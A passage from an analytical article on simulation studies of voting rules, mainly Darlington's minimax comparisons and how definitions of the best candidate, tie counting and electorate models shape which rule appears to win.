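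A program can easily record how often two definitions pick the same candidate. If they agree in 98% of elections, a large gap between two rules can't be due to the choice between those definitions. If they agree in only 60%, the study needs to report results for each definition.

### Definitions that favour a rule

The definition of the best candidate can decide in advance which voting rule wins. The plainest case is defining the best candidate as the one with the highest total rating, since range voting always elects that candidate. Defining the best candidate as the most central one similarly favors Condorcet-consistent rules in a symmetric spatial model, where they elect that candidate unless the sample of voters is lopsided. Range voting also benefits if voters know their exact distance from every candidate, which Darlington calls an unrealistic advantage. *Which voting rule is most likely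 to choose the “best” candidate?* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2014) finds that Black's rule tends to do best, but it also uses a spatial model, which suits Condorcet-consistent rules such as Black's.

Defining the best candidate by true quality suits rules such as Borda and Kemeny. Darlington notes that both were designed for voters who share the same goals, and expects them to do worse when voters' goals conflict.

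Definitions based on small changes favor minimax the most. Suppose the best candidate is the one who could become the Condorcet winner with the fewest extra supporters. Each new voter who ranks a candidate first reduces all of that candidate's defeats by one vote, so the candidate whose largest defeat is smallest needs the fewest new voters. Minimax always elects that candidate, so it would score 100% on any electorate.

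The study with one changed vote comes close to this. Its 75 voters rank every candidate, so every margin is an odd number, and the original Condorcet winner leads each rival by at least one vote. Moving that candidate from first to last on one ballot lowers each lead by two, so the candidate can lose to a rival by at most one vote. No defeat can be smaller than that, so minimax must elect the original winner or put them in a tie, and it can fail only when it breaks a tie the wrong way. Minimax did better than Schulze in that study, but this is weak evidence that it would choose better winners after a larger change of opinion.

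Darlington uses the example of a village choosing a mayor to defend small changes as a standard. Three candidates each want a park in a different place, and they form a cycle in which each loses to one of the others by more than 200 votes out of 605. The fourth, D, wants further study and loses to each of the other three by a single vote. Darlington considers D the obvious winner, because D would become the Condorcet winner if one voter moved D from last place to first. Minimax elects D, but 18 of the 21 rules Darlington checked do not.

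But 303 of the 605 voters rank D last, and in Darlington's story they feel strongly about it, whereas D's supporters only find the position reasonable. The four candidates have nearly equal Borda scores of 909, 908, 907 and 906, and D's is the lowest. If the voters' ratings matched the story, D could easily have the lowest total rating too. D is therefore the right choice for someone who wants the winner to need the smallest change of opinion, but probably not for someone who wants the highest total rating.

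Scoring the same elections by several definitions reduces the danger of such built-in advantages. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* does this with measures adapted from welfare economics and information theory. But the definitions need to differ in substance. In a symmetric spatial model, Darlington's hidden winner, future winner and most central candidate are usually the same person, so a rule that passes all three tests has not passed three independent ones.

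## Counting hits, misses and ties

Even after a researcher has defined the best candidate, which rule looks better can still depend on the method of counting. The 2016 studies of minimax help show how, because Darlington published the raw counts behind the percentages, so readers can tally them differently.

### Ten studies of minimax

Ten of the eleven studies place voters and candidates on two normally distributed issues and leave out quality. They use definitions of the best candidate from the previous section:

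| Study | Best candidate | Rules compared with minimax | Elections counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 (error) | Condorcet winner before random errors | Schulze, Copeland, Coombs, Hare, plurality, approval, two "sum" rules | Cycles |
| 3 (sampling) | Condorcet winner among all 200 voters, of whom 75 vote | The same | Cycles |
| 4 (centrism) | Most central | Schulze, Copeland | Cycles |
| 5 (centrism) | Most central | Coombs, Hare, plurality, approval | All |
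| 6, 7, 8 | As in the error, sampling and centrism studies | Kemeny | Cycles |
| 9 | Condorcet winner before skewing | Schulze | Cycles |
| 10 | Condorcet winner before one changed vote | Schulze | Cycles |

The two sum rules are Darlington's own variations on minimax. One elects the candidate with the smallest total margin of defeat, and the other squares the margins before adding them.

Study 1 used 5 to 20 candidates and 75 to 275 voters, and minimax led every comparison. The other studies used 75 voters and 100,000 counted elections per comparison. They had ten candidates, or four when Kemeny was included, because Kemeny takes too long to compute with more candidates.

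A rule scored a hit if it elected the best candidate, a miss if it elected someone else, and a tie if it named more than one winner. The main results give each rule's hits as a percentage of minimax's hits in the same elections:

| Rule | Mean | Centrism | Sampling | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Schulze | 91.4 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Coombs | 88.7 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 89.6 |
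| Sum of squared defeats | 71.4 | – | 66.9 | 75.8 |
| Sum of defeats | 71.2 | – | 66.8 | 75.6 |
| Hare | 57.9 | 55.6 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Kemeny | 54.0 | 45.7 | 47.4 | 68.8 |
| Plurality | 42.7 | 34.0 | 46.3 | 47.8 |
| Approval | 20.6 | 11.7 | 21.1 | 29.1 |
| Copeland | 8.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 16.4 |

With ten candidates, minimax found the best one in 34% of the cycles in the error study and 48% in the sampling study, so a score of 100 doesn't mean that it always succeeded.

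Studies 9 and 10 compared minimax only with Schulze, the rule that had come closest to it. When skewed opinions caused the cycle, minimax had 74,469 hits and Schulze had 73,880. When one changed vote caused it, minimax had 80,520 hits and Schulze had 71,255.

### Ties counted as failures

If two rules both elect the best candidate, or both fail to, the election gives no reason to prefer either. The informative elections are the *decisive trials*, in which one rule scores a hit and the other doesn't. The error study had 6,833 decisive trials between minimax and Schulze, and minimax won 76% of them. That looks like a rout, but the full counts explain where the wins came from:

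| | Schulze hit | Schulze miss | Schulze tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax hit | 29,068 | 1,756 | 3,457 |
| Minimax miss | 1,620 | 57,647 | 6,452 |

Darlington counted a tie as a failure, so minimax's 5,213 wins include 3,457 elections in which Schulze produced a tie. When both rules named a single winner, minimax led 1,756 to 1,620, or 52%.

Minimax has no row for ties because it had a tie-breaker. If two candidates have equally large worst defeats, the tie-breaker compares their second-worst results, then their third-worst, and so on. Without it, minimax tied in 386 of 1,000 cycles with four candidates and 75 voters. With it, minimax tied in only two of 300,000 cycles with ten candidates. The studies compared minimax with this tie-breaker to Schulze without one.

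The *sign test* shows whether the remaining gaps could be due to chance. If two rules are equally good, each should win about half the decisive trials. When one wins *a* and the other *b*, the test calculates

*z* = (*a* − *b*)/√(*a* + *b*).

Chance alone puts *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 about one time in twenty. For 1,756 to 1,620, *z* is 136/58.1, or 2.34, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 2% of the time. The same calculation for the other comparisons gives:

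| Opponent and study | Minimax's share, ties as failures | Minimax–opponent, without ties | Chance of so large a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze, error | 76% | 1,756–1,620 | 2% |
| Schulze, sampling | 82% | 1,085–1,057 | 55% |
| Schulze, centrism | 82% | 1,221–1,160 | 21% |
| Copeland, error | 95% | 1,361–1,548 | 0.05% |
| Copeland, sampling | 99% | 374–321 | 4% |
| Copeland, centrism | 99% | 405–360 | 10% |
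| Sum of defeats, error | 96% | 226–350 | Below 0.001% |
| Sum of squared defeats, error | 99% | 27–53 | 0.4% |

Minimax with its tie-breaker has a significant lead over Schulze only in the error study. Across all three studies, it wins 4,062 trials to Schulze's 3,837, a gap that would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The lead is therefore probably real, but minimax wins only 51.4% of these trials, far below the 76–82% in the published results.

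Three results reverse. Copeland, last in the main table, beat minimax in the error study when it named a single winner, and so did both sum rules. In the sampling study, the sum rules were level with minimax or too close to it to distinguish. Darlington's second paper still cites winning percentages of 96 or more for minimax against the sum rules, although those percentages come almost entirely from ties.

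Leaving out ties has a drawback too. Copeland tied in 83% of the cycles in the error study and 96% in the other two, so the few elections that remain may be unusual. Copeland picks good winners in those elections, but that doesn't help an organisation that needs a result every time.

### Other ways to treat a tie

A tie is a nuisance in a club with 75 members, but the club can break it by tossing a coin. If a rule ties two candidates and one of them is the best, the toss will pick the best candidate half the time. A program can therefore score such a tie as half a hit, or a third of a hit if the best candidate is in a three-way tie. Darlington didn't record whether the best candidate was among those tied, so nobody can work out this score from the published counts.

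A later study by Darlington, on predicting the future Condorcet winner after small changes of opinion, treated ties in three different ways. Minimax had its tie-breaker, Black, Coombs and Hare broke ties at random, and Schulze and Copeland had their ties counted as failures. Out of 100,000 elections, the hits were:

| Rule | Hits | Ties left unbroken |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 73,017 | 2 |
| Schulze | 67,965 | 10,157 |
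| Black | 47,901 | – |
| Coombs | 46,223 | – |
| Hare | 27,507 | – |
| Copeland | 2,057 | 97,619 |

If every Schulze tie had been between the future winner and one other candidate, breaking the ties by coin toss would have raised Schulze's expected score to about 73,044, level with minimax. Some ties probably didn't include the future winner, so the true figure would be lower. But the treatment of ties could account for most of Schulze's deficit.

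Darlington checked whether minimax's lead over Schulze came only from ties, using three million elections (a million each with 75, 100 and 500 voters) and leaving out those in which Schulze tied. Minimax chose the better winner in 743 elections and Schulze in 633. Chance would produce such a gap only about 0.3% of the time.

Another count covered only the elections in which minimax had used its tie-breaker, and minimax beat Schulze in those by 700 to 566. If both counts come from the same three million elections, as Darlington's description implies, subtracting this count from the earlier one leaves 43 for minimax and 67 for Schulze. Minimax's whole lead therefore came from elections in which it used its tie-breaker. Schulze did better when both rules named a winner without a tie-breaker, although the numbers are small.

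Darlington concluded that no new tie-breaker could make Schulze outperform minimax. That doesn't follow, because the check left out exactly the elections in which a Schulze tie-breaker would make a difference.

The latest version of the second paper drops these studies and uses a stricter method. Darlington leaves out every election in which any of the tested rules ties, because he considers ties rare in large elections, and defines the better winner as the one with the higher average rating. In 100,000 cycles with 100 voters, minimax and Schulze disagreed 3,965 times, and minimax picked the better winner in 2,021 of those, or 51.0%. In 10,000 cycles with 1,000 voters, they disagreed 46 times, and minimax picked the better winner in 25. Chance could easily explain both gaps. Darlington calls the rules "essentially tied" in the quality of their winners, and prefers minimax because it is simpler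 and has a good tie-breaker.

### From cycles to all elections

Minimax and Schulze disagree only in elections with cycles, so comparing them on just those elections is efficient. But a percentage based on those elections alone greatly exaggerates how much the choice between the two rules matters.

In the sampling study, minimax had 47,911 hits in 100,000 cycles and Schulze had 44,304, a gap of 3.6 percentage points. With ten candidates and 75 voters, cycles occurred in about one election in 38, or 2.6%. Over all elections, the gap is therefore about 3.6 × 0.026, or 0.1 point, so minimax would find the best candidate in one more election per thousand. This is an estimate, since the sampling study also required a Condorcet winner among the 200 potential voters. Without ties, minimax's lead was 28 hits, or one election in about 135,000.

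The centrism studies show how misleading the share of decisive trials can be. The gaps for Schulze and Copeland are estimates from cycles, and the rest come directly from Study 5:

| Opponent | Minimax's share of decisive trials | Minimax's lead in hits over all elections |
|---|---|---|
| Coombs | 76% | 4.6 points |
| Schulze | 82% | About 0.1 point |
| Hare | 94% | 38.0 points |
| Plurality | 96% | 56.5 points |
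| Approval | 98% | 75.6 points |
| Copeland | 99% | About 1.4 points |

Measured by share of decisive trials, Schulze did worse than Coombs, and Copeland did worst of all. Over all elections, Schulze and Copeland, which are both Condorcet-consistent, were closest to minimax, and nearly all of Copeland's deficit came from ties. Hare's deficit was large by either measure. Approval's deficit depends partly on how many candidates its voters approved, which was set arbitrarily.

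Restricting a study to cycles can also make an opponent look better. Hare won 34% of the decisive trials in the error study and 25% in the sampling study, which both counted only cycles, but 6% in the centrism study, which counted all elections. The studies define the best candidate differently, so the restriction may not explain the whole difference. But most of Hare's failures in Study 5 came in elections with a Condorcet winner, which a study of cycles leaves out.

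Darlington now recommends a version of minimax called Smith/minimax. With four candidates and 25 voters, the program had to run almost 46 million elections to find 1,000 in which Smith/minimax and ordinary minimax chose different winners. Smith/minimax picked the better winner in 752 of these and ordinary minimax did in the other 248, a net gain of 504, or one better result in about 91,000 elections. Smith/minimax doesn't noticeably improve the average winner, but it may still be worth using because it never elects a candidate who loses every two-way contest.

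### The comparison with Condorcet-Hare

Minimax's lead over Condorcet-Hare is much larger. Darlington compared the two rules in 32 settings, combining 3, 5, 10 or 15 candidates with 15, 35, 75 or 155 voters and two or three issues. In each setting, the program ran until the rules had disagreed in 1,000 elections. Minimax chose the better winner in 561 to 876 of them, averaging 763. Even the smallest lead, 561 to 439, would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 tries. Darlington has reported identical counts under two definitions of the better winner, the more central candidate and the one with the higher average rating, so it is unclear which definition produced them. The two definitions usually agree in this model. Minimax probably leads because Hare tends to eliminate central candidates positioned between close rivals.

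Running each setting until it reaches 1,000 disagreements makes the percentages equally precise, but it doesn't show how often the rules disagree. In another study in the same paper, with ten candidates and 100 voters, the rules disagreed in 72,903 of 100,000 cycles, and minimax chose better in 58,281 of those. If cycles occur in 2.6% of elections, as they did with 75 voters, minimax chooses better in about 1.5% of all elections and Condorcet-Hare in about 0.4%. Both figures shrink as the electorate grows.

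These overall figures are more useful than the 80% share for weighing minimax's better winners against Condorcet-Hare's stronger resistance to strategy. It also matters how much better the winners are, which these tallies don't show.

### Making the count reliable

Darlington ran both rules on the same electorates, which makes small differences between them much easier to detect. In most elections the rules both succeed or both fail, so those elections add no noise to the difference. In the sampling study, running minimax and Schulze on separate sets of electorates would have taken roughly twenty times as many elections to measure the difference equally well.

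The number of decisive trials determines how small a lead a study can detect. If one rule truly wins 55% of them, a study needs about 800 for an 80% chance of a significant result. If the true share is 51%, it needs about 20,000. In the sampling study, only 2.1% of cycles were decisive without a tie, so reaching 20,000 would take nearly a million cycles, or about 35 million elections. A lead that takes so many elections to detect is too small to affect anyone's choice of rule.

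A study also needs to state how it breaks ties, because giving one rule a good tie-breaker and its rivals none can by itself create a lead. An obvious tie-breaker can also work badly. When two candidates tied under minimax, Darlington tried electing whichever of them beat the other. In 10,000 tied elections with five candidates, this picked the more central of the two only 4,229 times, worse than a coin toss. Dividing each margin of defeat by the number of voters who expressed a preference in that contest picked the more central one 5,344 times and left 424 ties. In a separate test with ten candidates, the tie-breaker from the main studies disagreed with an arbitrary choice 5,486 times and picked the more central candidate in 63% of those cases.

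Darlington began without a favourite, but redesigned the simulations to focus on minimax after it kept coming first. That is a reasonable way to explore a question, and Darlington was open about it. But the redesigned studies are weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance, because Darlington already expected minimax to win when choosing the opponents, the definitions and the treatment of ties. Fixing the method of counting before seeing any results would remove this doubt.

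Darlington found a programming error in an earlier, smaller comparison of minimax with Condorcet-Hare and replaced it with the study of 32 settings. The Kemeny results from 2016 may also be due to a programming error, because they show a large gap between two similar rules. When three of four candidates form a cycle and all beat the fourth, Kemeny and minimax pick the same winner, ties aside, unless minimax elects the fourth. In the sampling study, in elections where neither rule tied, minimax alone found the best candidate 18,690 times and Kemeny alone only 1,022 times. Someone should rerun the comparison before using it as evidence against Kemeny.

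### A voting service changes its default

In 2017, the computer scientist Andrew Myers changed the default rule of his Condorcet Internet Voting Service (CIVS) from Schulze to minimax. According to Darlington, Myers cited an earlier version of the second paper as the main reason. CIVS added minimax to its software in a release that December. Myers created the service in 2003, and it has run more than 25,000 polls and elections for clubs and other private groups.

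CIVS's *The Marquis de Condorcet* still cites the simulations as showing that minimax with Darlington's tie-breaker is the best Condorcet-consistent rule. It also gives reasons that don't depend on the simulations: minimax takes little computation, and it elects the candidate who would need the fewest extra ballots to become the Condorcet winner. For groups worried about burying, CIVS suggests a version of Condorcet-Hare.

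The choice of rule rarely changes the winner. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports Myers's finding that 83% of nonpolitical CIVS elections with at least 10 votes had a Condorcet winner, as did 98.8% of those with at least 300. Some of the others may have had tied two-way contests instead of cycles. Ties are most common in small polls, so a good tie-breaker is useful to a service like this, and the new default is reasonable even though the simulations give little evidence that minimax itself finds better winners than Schulze. Anyone viewing a CIVS poll can see who would have won under each of the service's five rules.

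## Comparing many rules under several models

Minimax's lead in Darlington's studies came from one kind of electorate, in which voters and candidates follow the same normal distribution. Running the same rules under other models shows whether such a lead depends on the model. Green-Armytage and colleagues made this comparison for 54 rules, using six sources of voters.

### Fifty-four rules and six electorates

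All their elections have three candidates. If first place is worth 1 point and last place 0, a scoring rule depends only on the value of second place. The researchers tried eleven values, from 0 (plurality) through 0.5 (Borda) to 1 (anti-plurality). The same eleven values give eleven elimination rules, which drop the candidate with the fewest points and hold a majority vote between the other two. Hare is at one end of this family and Coombs at the other. Two more families of eleven elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise, one family uses a scoring rule, as Black does, and the other uses an elimination rule, as Condorcet-Hare does. The last ten rules include range, approval, minimax and *random dictator*, which draws one ballot and elects its first choice.

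Two of the six sources use surveys in which people rated politicians. The German Politbarometer supplied 610 surveys from 1977 to 2008, typically with about 1,000 respondents each. Every set of three politicians in a survey makes one election, which gives 126,637 elections. The American National Election Studies supplied 847 elections from ten presidential years. The other four sources are impartial culture, impartial anonymous culture, and spatial models with one and eight dimensions. Each produced 30,000 elections with 99 voters.

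These are the results for twelve of the rules on the German data:

| Rule | Utilitarian hit rate | Resistance to strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 100% | 18.1% |
| Range, each voter's ratings stretched | 95.5% | 70.3% |
| Borda | 95.4% | 62.3% |
| Approval | 95.4% | 71.9% |
| Black | 95.2% | 76.9% |
| Minimax | 95.2% | 84.6% |
| Condorcet-Hare | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| Coombs | 94.9% | 65.7% |
| Hare | 94.5% | 98.0% |
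| Plurality | 90.3% | 77.5% |
| Anti-plurality | 87.7% | 55.1% |
| Random dictator | 51.8% | 100% |

Of the 54 rules, 45 have hit rates between 94% and 95.5%. Random dictator's score helps explain why they are so close. It equals the average share of first choices that go to the best candidate, so in a typical three-way German election the best candidate gets about half the first choices, and almost any rule will elect a candidate with that much support. The Condorcet-consistent rules differ by at most 0.2 percentage points, because nearly every election has a Condorcet winner.

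A difference of a tenth of a point between two rules means little, because the elections aren't independent. A survey covering 21 politicians yields 1,330 elections, all from the same pool of respondents. If the elections were independent, the margin of error for a hit rate of 95% would be only about 0.1 points.

Resistance to strategy varies far more. Range voting's resistance score rises from 18% to 70% if voters stretch their ratings to fill the scale, because sincere voters then have less room to exaggerate.

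Adding a Condorcet provision, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, also helps. It raises Borda's resistance from 62% to 77% (the result is Black's rule) and range voting's from 18% to 71%. Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that the provision can never make a safe election manipulable, as long as the original rule lets any majority that knows the other ballots elect whomever it wants. Suppose nobody can manipulate an election under such a rule, and A wins:

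1. No majority prefers another candidate B to A, because that majority could have elected B. Ties aside, A is therefore the Condorcet winner and also wins under the amended rule.
2. The voters who prefer B to A are a minority who already rank B above A, so they can't make B beat A in a two-way contest.
3. They may be able to create a cycle, but the original rule then decides the election, and they couldn't manipulate that rule.

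Anti-plurality fails the proof's condition. If 40 voters all rank A last, the other 60 can't elect A, because they can't give both rivals 40 last places each.

The provision doesn't change Hare's resistance in three-candidate elections, but it raises the hit rate from 94.5% to 95.2%. Raising the hit rate further greatly reduces resistance. Moving from Condorcet-Hare to approval adds 0.2 points to the hit rate and lowers resistance by 26 points. Moving to range adds 4.8 points to the hit rate and lowers resistance by 80, assuming voters don't stretch their ratings.

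### Which models agree

The researchers measured how closely the 54 scores from one source track those from another. The correlations with the German survey are:

| Source | Hit rates | Resistance to strategy |
|---|---|---|
| American survey | 0.946 | 0.990 |
| Spatial, eight dimensions | 0.987 | 0.810 (as printed) |
| Impartial anonymous culture | 0.862 | 0.979 |
| Impartial culture | 0.841 | 0.566 |
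| Spatial, one dimension | 0.589 | 0.810 |

The first 0.810 can't be right. Resistance scores from the American survey correlate at 0.990 with the German ones and at 0.977 with those from eight dimensions. Two sets of numbers that are so close to a third must have a correlation with each other of at least

0.990 × 0.977 − √((1 − 0.990²)(1 − 0.977²)) = 0.937.

The printed figure was probably copied from the one-dimensional model. Once that is corrected, the two surveys, the eight-dimensional model, and impartial anonymous culture all give closely matching results for resistance.

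Random dictator makes the models' agreement about hit rates look stronger than it is. It scores so far below the other rules that it accounts for about 90% of the variation among the German hit rates, so two models can have a high correlation mainly because random dictator does badly in both. Leaving it out would give a better test of agreement.

Impartial culture produces different resistance scores from the other models because its elections are so close. With 99 voters, the winner of a two-way contest typically leads by about eight votes, and nearly half the electorate prefers the loser. Under most rules, a group that large can easily make up the difference, so most resistance scores are close to zero. The main exceptions are Hare, anti-plurality and rules similar to them. With only nine voters, the scores from impartial culture are closer to those from the other models.

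In the one-dimensional model, no voter ranks the middle candidate last. Green-Armytage and colleagues consider this reasonable for a choice between spending levels, but totally inconsistent with how people rank politicians. This pattern also affects which rules are hard to manipulate. Condorcet-anti-plurality, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places if there is no Condorcet winner, resists strategy better than Hare in this model. Suppose the middle candidate B is the Condorcet winner, and A's supporters rank B last to create a cycle. To win, A can have no more than a third of the last places. Everyone who prefers C to A ranks A last, so the strategy can work only if A beats C by at least two to one. Under Condorcet-Hare, A can win by beating C by any margin, provided B has the fewest first choices.

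In five of the six sources, a scoring rule has the highest hit rate for total ratings of any rule that uses rankings, although it ties for first in the American survey. This fits the theorem of Apesteguia and colleagues, which favours scoring rules when ratings are independent. In the sixth source, the one-dimensional model, every scoring rule does worse than the Condorcet-consistent rules.

Borda can fail when voters and candidates lie on a line. Suppose voters follow a standard normal distribution, with A at 0.2, B at −0.3 and C at −0.5. A is nearest the centre, so A is the Condorcet winner and has the highest average rating. A beats B with 52.0% of the vote and C with 56.0%, for an average of 1.08 Borda points per voter. B gets 48.0% against A but 65.5% against C, for an average of 1.14, and wins. B gains from having C close by on the side away from the centre, and A would win if C were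 not running.

### Five candidates, spread out or close together

Merrill compared seven rules by both Condorcet efficiency and social utility efficiency. Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* reproduces results from Merrill's later book for elections with five candidates and 1,000 voters. The results cover random ratings and eight spatial settings, which differ in the number of issues, the correlation between them, and the spread of the candidates. The two spatial settings below have two uncorrelated issues. "Wide" means that candidates are as spread out as voters, and "narrow" means half as spread out. All figures are percentages.

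| Rule | Condorcet: random | Wide | Narrow | Social utility: random | Wide | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 85 | 89 | 86 | 95 | 98 | 96 |
| Black | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 98 | 96 |
| Approval | 67 | 81 | 75 | 90 | 97 | 95 |
| Coombs | 90 | 95 | 90 | 87 | 96 | 92 |
| Hare | 88 | 83 | 38 | 82 | 91 | 52 |
| Runoff | 82 | 79 | 39 | 81 | 88 | 48 |
| Plurality | 60 | 61 | 27 | 70 | 74 | 22 |

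The rules' order by social utility efficiency matches this table in all nine of Merrill's settings, apart from ties, but the gaps between rules vary widely. Hare trails Borda by 7 points when candidates are widely spread and by 44 when they are close together. Plurality does worst when candidates are close together and there are two correlated issues. Its efficiency is then −1%, slightly worse than choosing a candidate at random.

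The ranking of rules by Condorcet efficiency is less stable. With random ratings, Hare beats both Borda and approval, but it falls far behind both in the narrow setting, where rivals on either side take first-choice votes from a central candidate.

Chamberlin and Cohen had found the same weakness in 1978, with four candidates and four issues. In their simulations with 1,000 voters, Hare elected the Condorcet winner 84% of the time when candidates were more spread out than voters, but only 32% when they were much less spread out. With the less spread-out candidates, plurality elected the candidate furthest from the centre in 38% of elections. When there were only 21 voters, Hare elected the Condorcet winner 72% of the time with these candidates, instead of 32%.

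Merrill's spatial results suggest that candidates who want to win would not converge on the median voter under plurality, the runoff or Hare. The narrow setting may therefore be less common under these rules, which perform worst in it.

The best candidate by one of Merrill's two measures is often not the best by the other. In the spatial settings, the candidate with the highest total rating was the Condorcet winner in 80–90% of the elections that had one. Yet Black's social utility efficiency is never more than two points below Borda's. Merrill points out that the Condorcet winner generally has a high total rating even when another candidate has the highest.

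The table's figures for random ratings are higher than Weber's exact results for five candidates, which were 91% for Borda and 65% for plurality. This is probably because Merrill stretched each voter's ratings to the same range before adding them up. In a large electorate, doing so would give 94.5% for Borda, 89.9% for approval and 66.8% for plurality, which is closer to the table's 95, 90 and 70. Two correct studies of "random voters" can therefore differ by several points.

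Merrill didn't test Condorcet-Hare, but Accurate Democracy estimates its efficiency from his other figures. With random ratings, 24% of elections have no Condorcet winner. If Borda's 95% applies to those elections, Black's overall 93% implies about 92% in the rest. Replacing Borda's 95% with Hare's 82% in the elections without a Condorcet winner gives Condorcet-Hare about 90% overall. The estimate for spatial voters is 95–97%. These figures are rough because the calculation assumes that Borda and Hare do as well with cycles as without them.

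### Other studies and other orders

Robert Bordley's conclusions changed over time. In 1983, he found that approval voting seemed a good choice for mass elections. Bordley (1985) refined the measures and ranked Borda first in general circumstances, followed by Copeland, approval and majority rule. When voters' ratings were highly correlated, all but two of the systems did quite well, as one would expect, since the voters mostly agreed.

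A *serial dictatorship*, in which one voter decides and others only break ties, did better in a polarised society than every system except Borda. Random dictator, which also lets one ballot decide, had the lowest hit rate of the 54 rules on the German data. This contrast suggests that results from a mostly united electorate should not be used to judge rules for a divided one.

Tideman and Plassmann tested 14 rules on a spatial model designed to reproduce the statistical structure of real elections. Black's rule tended to elect the best candidate most often, especially with few voters. Bucklin, plurality and anti-plurality tended to do worse than the other eleven, especially with many voters. In *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures*, Merrill and Tideman (1991) used American survey ratings and found that approval and a Condorcet-consistent rule elected candidates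 with very similar average ratings, while plurality elected candidates with significantly lower ones.

Darlington ranked 13 rules by how close their winners were to the average voter. The program ran 100,000 elections with ten candidates, 100 voters and two issues, and compared every pair of rules. The rules formed a consistent order, in which each beat all those below it:

| Rule, best first | Elections in which it did better than the next rule | Elections in which it did worse |
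|---|---|---|
| Range | 6,835 | 2,433 |
| Minimax | 317 | 252 |
| Black | 1,916 | 1,287 |
| Nanson | 4,623 | 460 |
| Schulze | 6,850 | 6,214 |
| Coombs | 10,813 | 9,737 |
| Borda | 22,320 | 10,253 |
| Majority judgment | 19,869 | 18,311 |
| Bucklin | 29,913 | 15,577 |
| Approval | 34,441 | 26,481 |
| Hare | 23,871 | 11,628 |
| Runoff | 38,682 | 4,411 |
| Plurality | – | – |

The order of the top rules is less certain than it looks. If one rule tied, Darlington counted the election as a win for the other rule unless that rule had elected the least central of the ten candidates. With an even number of voters, two-way contests can also end in ties, which gives Schulze more chances to tie. Ties probably explain most of Nanson's ten-to-one lead over Schulze, but the gaps between lower-ranked rules are much too large to explain this way. Minimax did better than plurality in 68,271 elections and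 worse in 2,118, and Coombs did better than Hare in 44,292 and worse in 6,888.

Plurality finishes at or near the bottom in all of these studies. When the standard is the total rating, Borda and the Condorcet-consistent rules usually score within a few points of each other.

Other findings depend on the set-up. Hare is within a point of Borda in the German three-candidate elections, but trails it by 57 points in Merrill's harshest setting. Approval is close to the top in the German data and in Merrill's results, but tenth of 13 in Darlington's ranking, where the average voter approved only about three of the ten candidates. Borda beats the Condorcet-consistent rules on total rating in most models, but they beat it on centrality in Darlington's. The choice between Borda and these rules therefore depends more on the model and on how the best candidate is defined than on either being better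 in general.

### How a quality term puts Borda ahead

Darlington also found that the order of minimax and Borda can reverse within a single family of models. Study 11, the last of the 2016 studies, added a quality term to the spatial model and defined the best candidate as the one with the highest average rating. It compared minimax with Borda, Kemeny, plurality, approval, Hare and Coombs. Only Borda beat minimax, but without the quality term, minimax beat Borda too.

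A two-way contest shows how this can happen. Suppose voters follow a standard normal distribution on a line and ratings fall by one point per unit of distance. A stands at the centre, and B stands at 1 but gets 0.6 points more for quality. Everyone to the left of 0.2 prefers A, so A wins with 58% of the vote. But those voters prefer A by at most 0.4 points, while everyone beyond 1 prefers B by 1.6, so B's average rating is 0.23 points higher than A's.

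Minimax elects A if A also beats the other candidates. Borda may elect B, because its scores partly reflect how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. A voter with a gap of 1.6 points between A and B is likely to rank more candidates between them than a voter with a gap of 0.4, and so gives B a larger lead in Borda points.

If ratings fell with the square of distance instead, A would be the best candidate by both majority and total rating in a large electorate of this kind, because B's quality lead of 0.6 would be too small to make up for a squared distance of 1 from the centre. The reversal therefore needs a particular combination of quality and distance, and a study should vary both.

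Darlington gives no figures for Study 11 and considers it of little practical importance, because Borda isn't Condorcet-consistent, is easy to manipulate, and does worse than minimax in a purely spatial model. The first two are reasons to prefer another rule, but they don't affect which rule finds the highest-rated candidate. The weight of the third depends on whether real candidates differ in quality, and the three-candidate rankings that favour spatial models don't show whether they do.

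### A setting that changes its meaning

Even a model with a single setting can mislead a researcher who changes the number of candidates. In the Mallows model, where *φ* controls how much voters disagree with a central ranking, keeping *φ* fixed while adding candidates makes voters more alike. The reason is clearest when the program builds each voter's ranking by adding candidates one at a time, from best to worst in the central ranking. Each new candidate starts at the bottom and moves up *j* places with probability proportional to *φ^j*.

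At *φ* = 0.5, a newcomer overtakes fewer than one candidate on average, however many are already in the ranking. The expected number of disagreements therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates, while the number of pairs grows with its square. For *m* candidates, the expected number is

*mφ*/(1 − *φ*) − the sum of *iφ^i*/(1 − *φ^i*) for *i* from 1 to *m*.

With a hundred candidates, this gives 97 disagreements among 4,950 pairs. A voter then disagrees with the central ranking on only 2% of pairs, compared with 30% for three candidates and 16% for ten. The electorate is almost unanimous, although *φ* hasn't changed.

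The normalised version described by Boehmer and colleagues sets the share of disagreements directly. A setting of 1 means that voters disagree with the central ranking on half of all pairs, as in impartial culture, and a setting of 0.6 means they disagree on 30%. The program finds the *φ* that produces this share. For example, a *φ* of about 0.73 with ten candidates produces the same share of disagreements as a *φ* of 0.5 with three.

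The choice of *φ* affects how hard the test is for plurality. With ten candidates and *φ* = 0.5, the best candidate averages 50% of first choices and the runner-up 25%. With *φ* = 0.73, the shares are 28% and 21%, so a small electorate is much more likely to put the wrong candidate first by chance. A study that keeps *φ* fixed while adding candidates could conclude that plurality works well with many candidates, when in fact the simulated voters have become more alike.

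*Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) recommends the normalised version in general and finds that it fits three real data sets better. But it allows for exceptions. For example, if the smartphones added to a list are worse than those already on it, voters may well agree on where to rank them, and the original model could fit better. The paper also warns that the problem gets worse in mixtures of two Mallows groups, which researchers might use to represent a divided electorate.

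### Eight scenarios in an open simulator

Mukherjee's *Electoral Systems Simulator* tests ten voting systems in eight scenarios. Nine of the systems are standard, including two proportional ones, and the tenth is hypothetical. The simulator measures the distance, on a unit square, from each system's result to the point with the smallest total distance to all voters.

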